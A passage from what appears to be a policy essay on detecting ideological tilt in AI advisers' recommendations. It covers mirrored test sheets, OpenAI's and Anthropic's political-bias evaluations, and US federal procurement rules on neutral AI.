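Mirroring works differently for regulation than for interest rates. Both goals of monetary policy change direction in a mirrored pair, so Ruth's heavier weight on output cancels out. In the dust example, tightening the limit always costs money and saves lives, and loosening it always does the reverse, so an adviser who values a prevented death at 15 million dollars will choose a stricter limit on both sheets. The researcher can distinguish such a weight from a general liking for rules by adding pairs in which all the costs and benefits are financial, such as a disclosure rule that costs firms money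 and saves investors money.

The same stages also apply here. The adviser first predicts the effects of each limit, then receives the agency's estimates, and finally the agency's value for a prevented death. If a gap closes once the adviser has the estimates, it came from the adviser's beliefs about the effects, which may resemble the errors Lee and colleagues found in predictions of policy effects. Finance, labor, the environment, product markets and technology each need their own sheets.

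### The developers' own neutrality tests

The tests for political bias that AI companies have published measure how a model discusses politics, not what it recommends. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unevenly, and refusing without good reason.

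The worst average score was 0.138, for o3, a model from early 2025. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

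The grades depend partly on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of cases, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. If each answer is an interest rate, the answers can be compared directly without a grader.

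Both tests would catch an adviser that writes a strong case for deregulation and a weak case against it, or refuses to write one of them. OpenAI's test would also catch some of the flattery that the two cover notes are meant to detect. But a model could write equally good essays for a rate rise and a rate cut and still recommend a rate 20 basis points too low every time. In most of Anthropic's pairs, the user has already chosen the side, so the responses don't show which side the model would choose.

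The tests may reward the wrong behavior in an adviser. OpenAI faults a model for stating a political opinion as its own. That is sensible for a public chatbot, but a central bank wants its adviser to make a recommendation. The tests also leave out important parts of a working system. OpenAI excluded web search, and Anthropic tested single replies, mostly on American politics. Anthropic found that standing instructions can noticeably change a model's even-handedness, which is another reason to test the full system.

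### Neutrality in American procurement rules

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to implement the order, requires new contracts for language models to address both principles. Agencies must at least obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, its summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the supplier's bias tests, and OMB gives pairs of political prompts as an example. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

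Agencies have begun to apply the memo. The Department of Energy, for example, gives its contracting officers instructions in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets suppliers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to too little scrutiny.

Even strict enforcement of the memo would miss most of the tilts described here. The memo sets no benchmark for a recommendation and no tolerance for deviations. It forbids developers to encode partisan judgments "intentionally", but a lean of 20 basis points could come from the training data without anyone choosing it. It also exempts judgments that the user's prompt asks for, so an agency could buy a neutral model and, as with SweetREX, instruct it to treat deleting regulations as the default.

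The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the US government, has since written its own contract clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, describe a strict draft from June. That draft would have required contractors to ensure neutrality, and it listed training data, standing instructions and the documents a system retrieves as possible sources of bias.

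The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most references to unbiased AI principles, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now only make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual and analytical questions accurately and objectively. The law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

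Two provisions of the final clause would help an agency test for policy tilt. The government may run its own automated assessments for bias and any other factor it chooses, which could include mirrored sheets on rates or rules. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias. But a contractor can report only the increases it measures, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published test would detect a 20-point shift in a recommended interest rate, so the agency would have to rerun its own sheets after every update.
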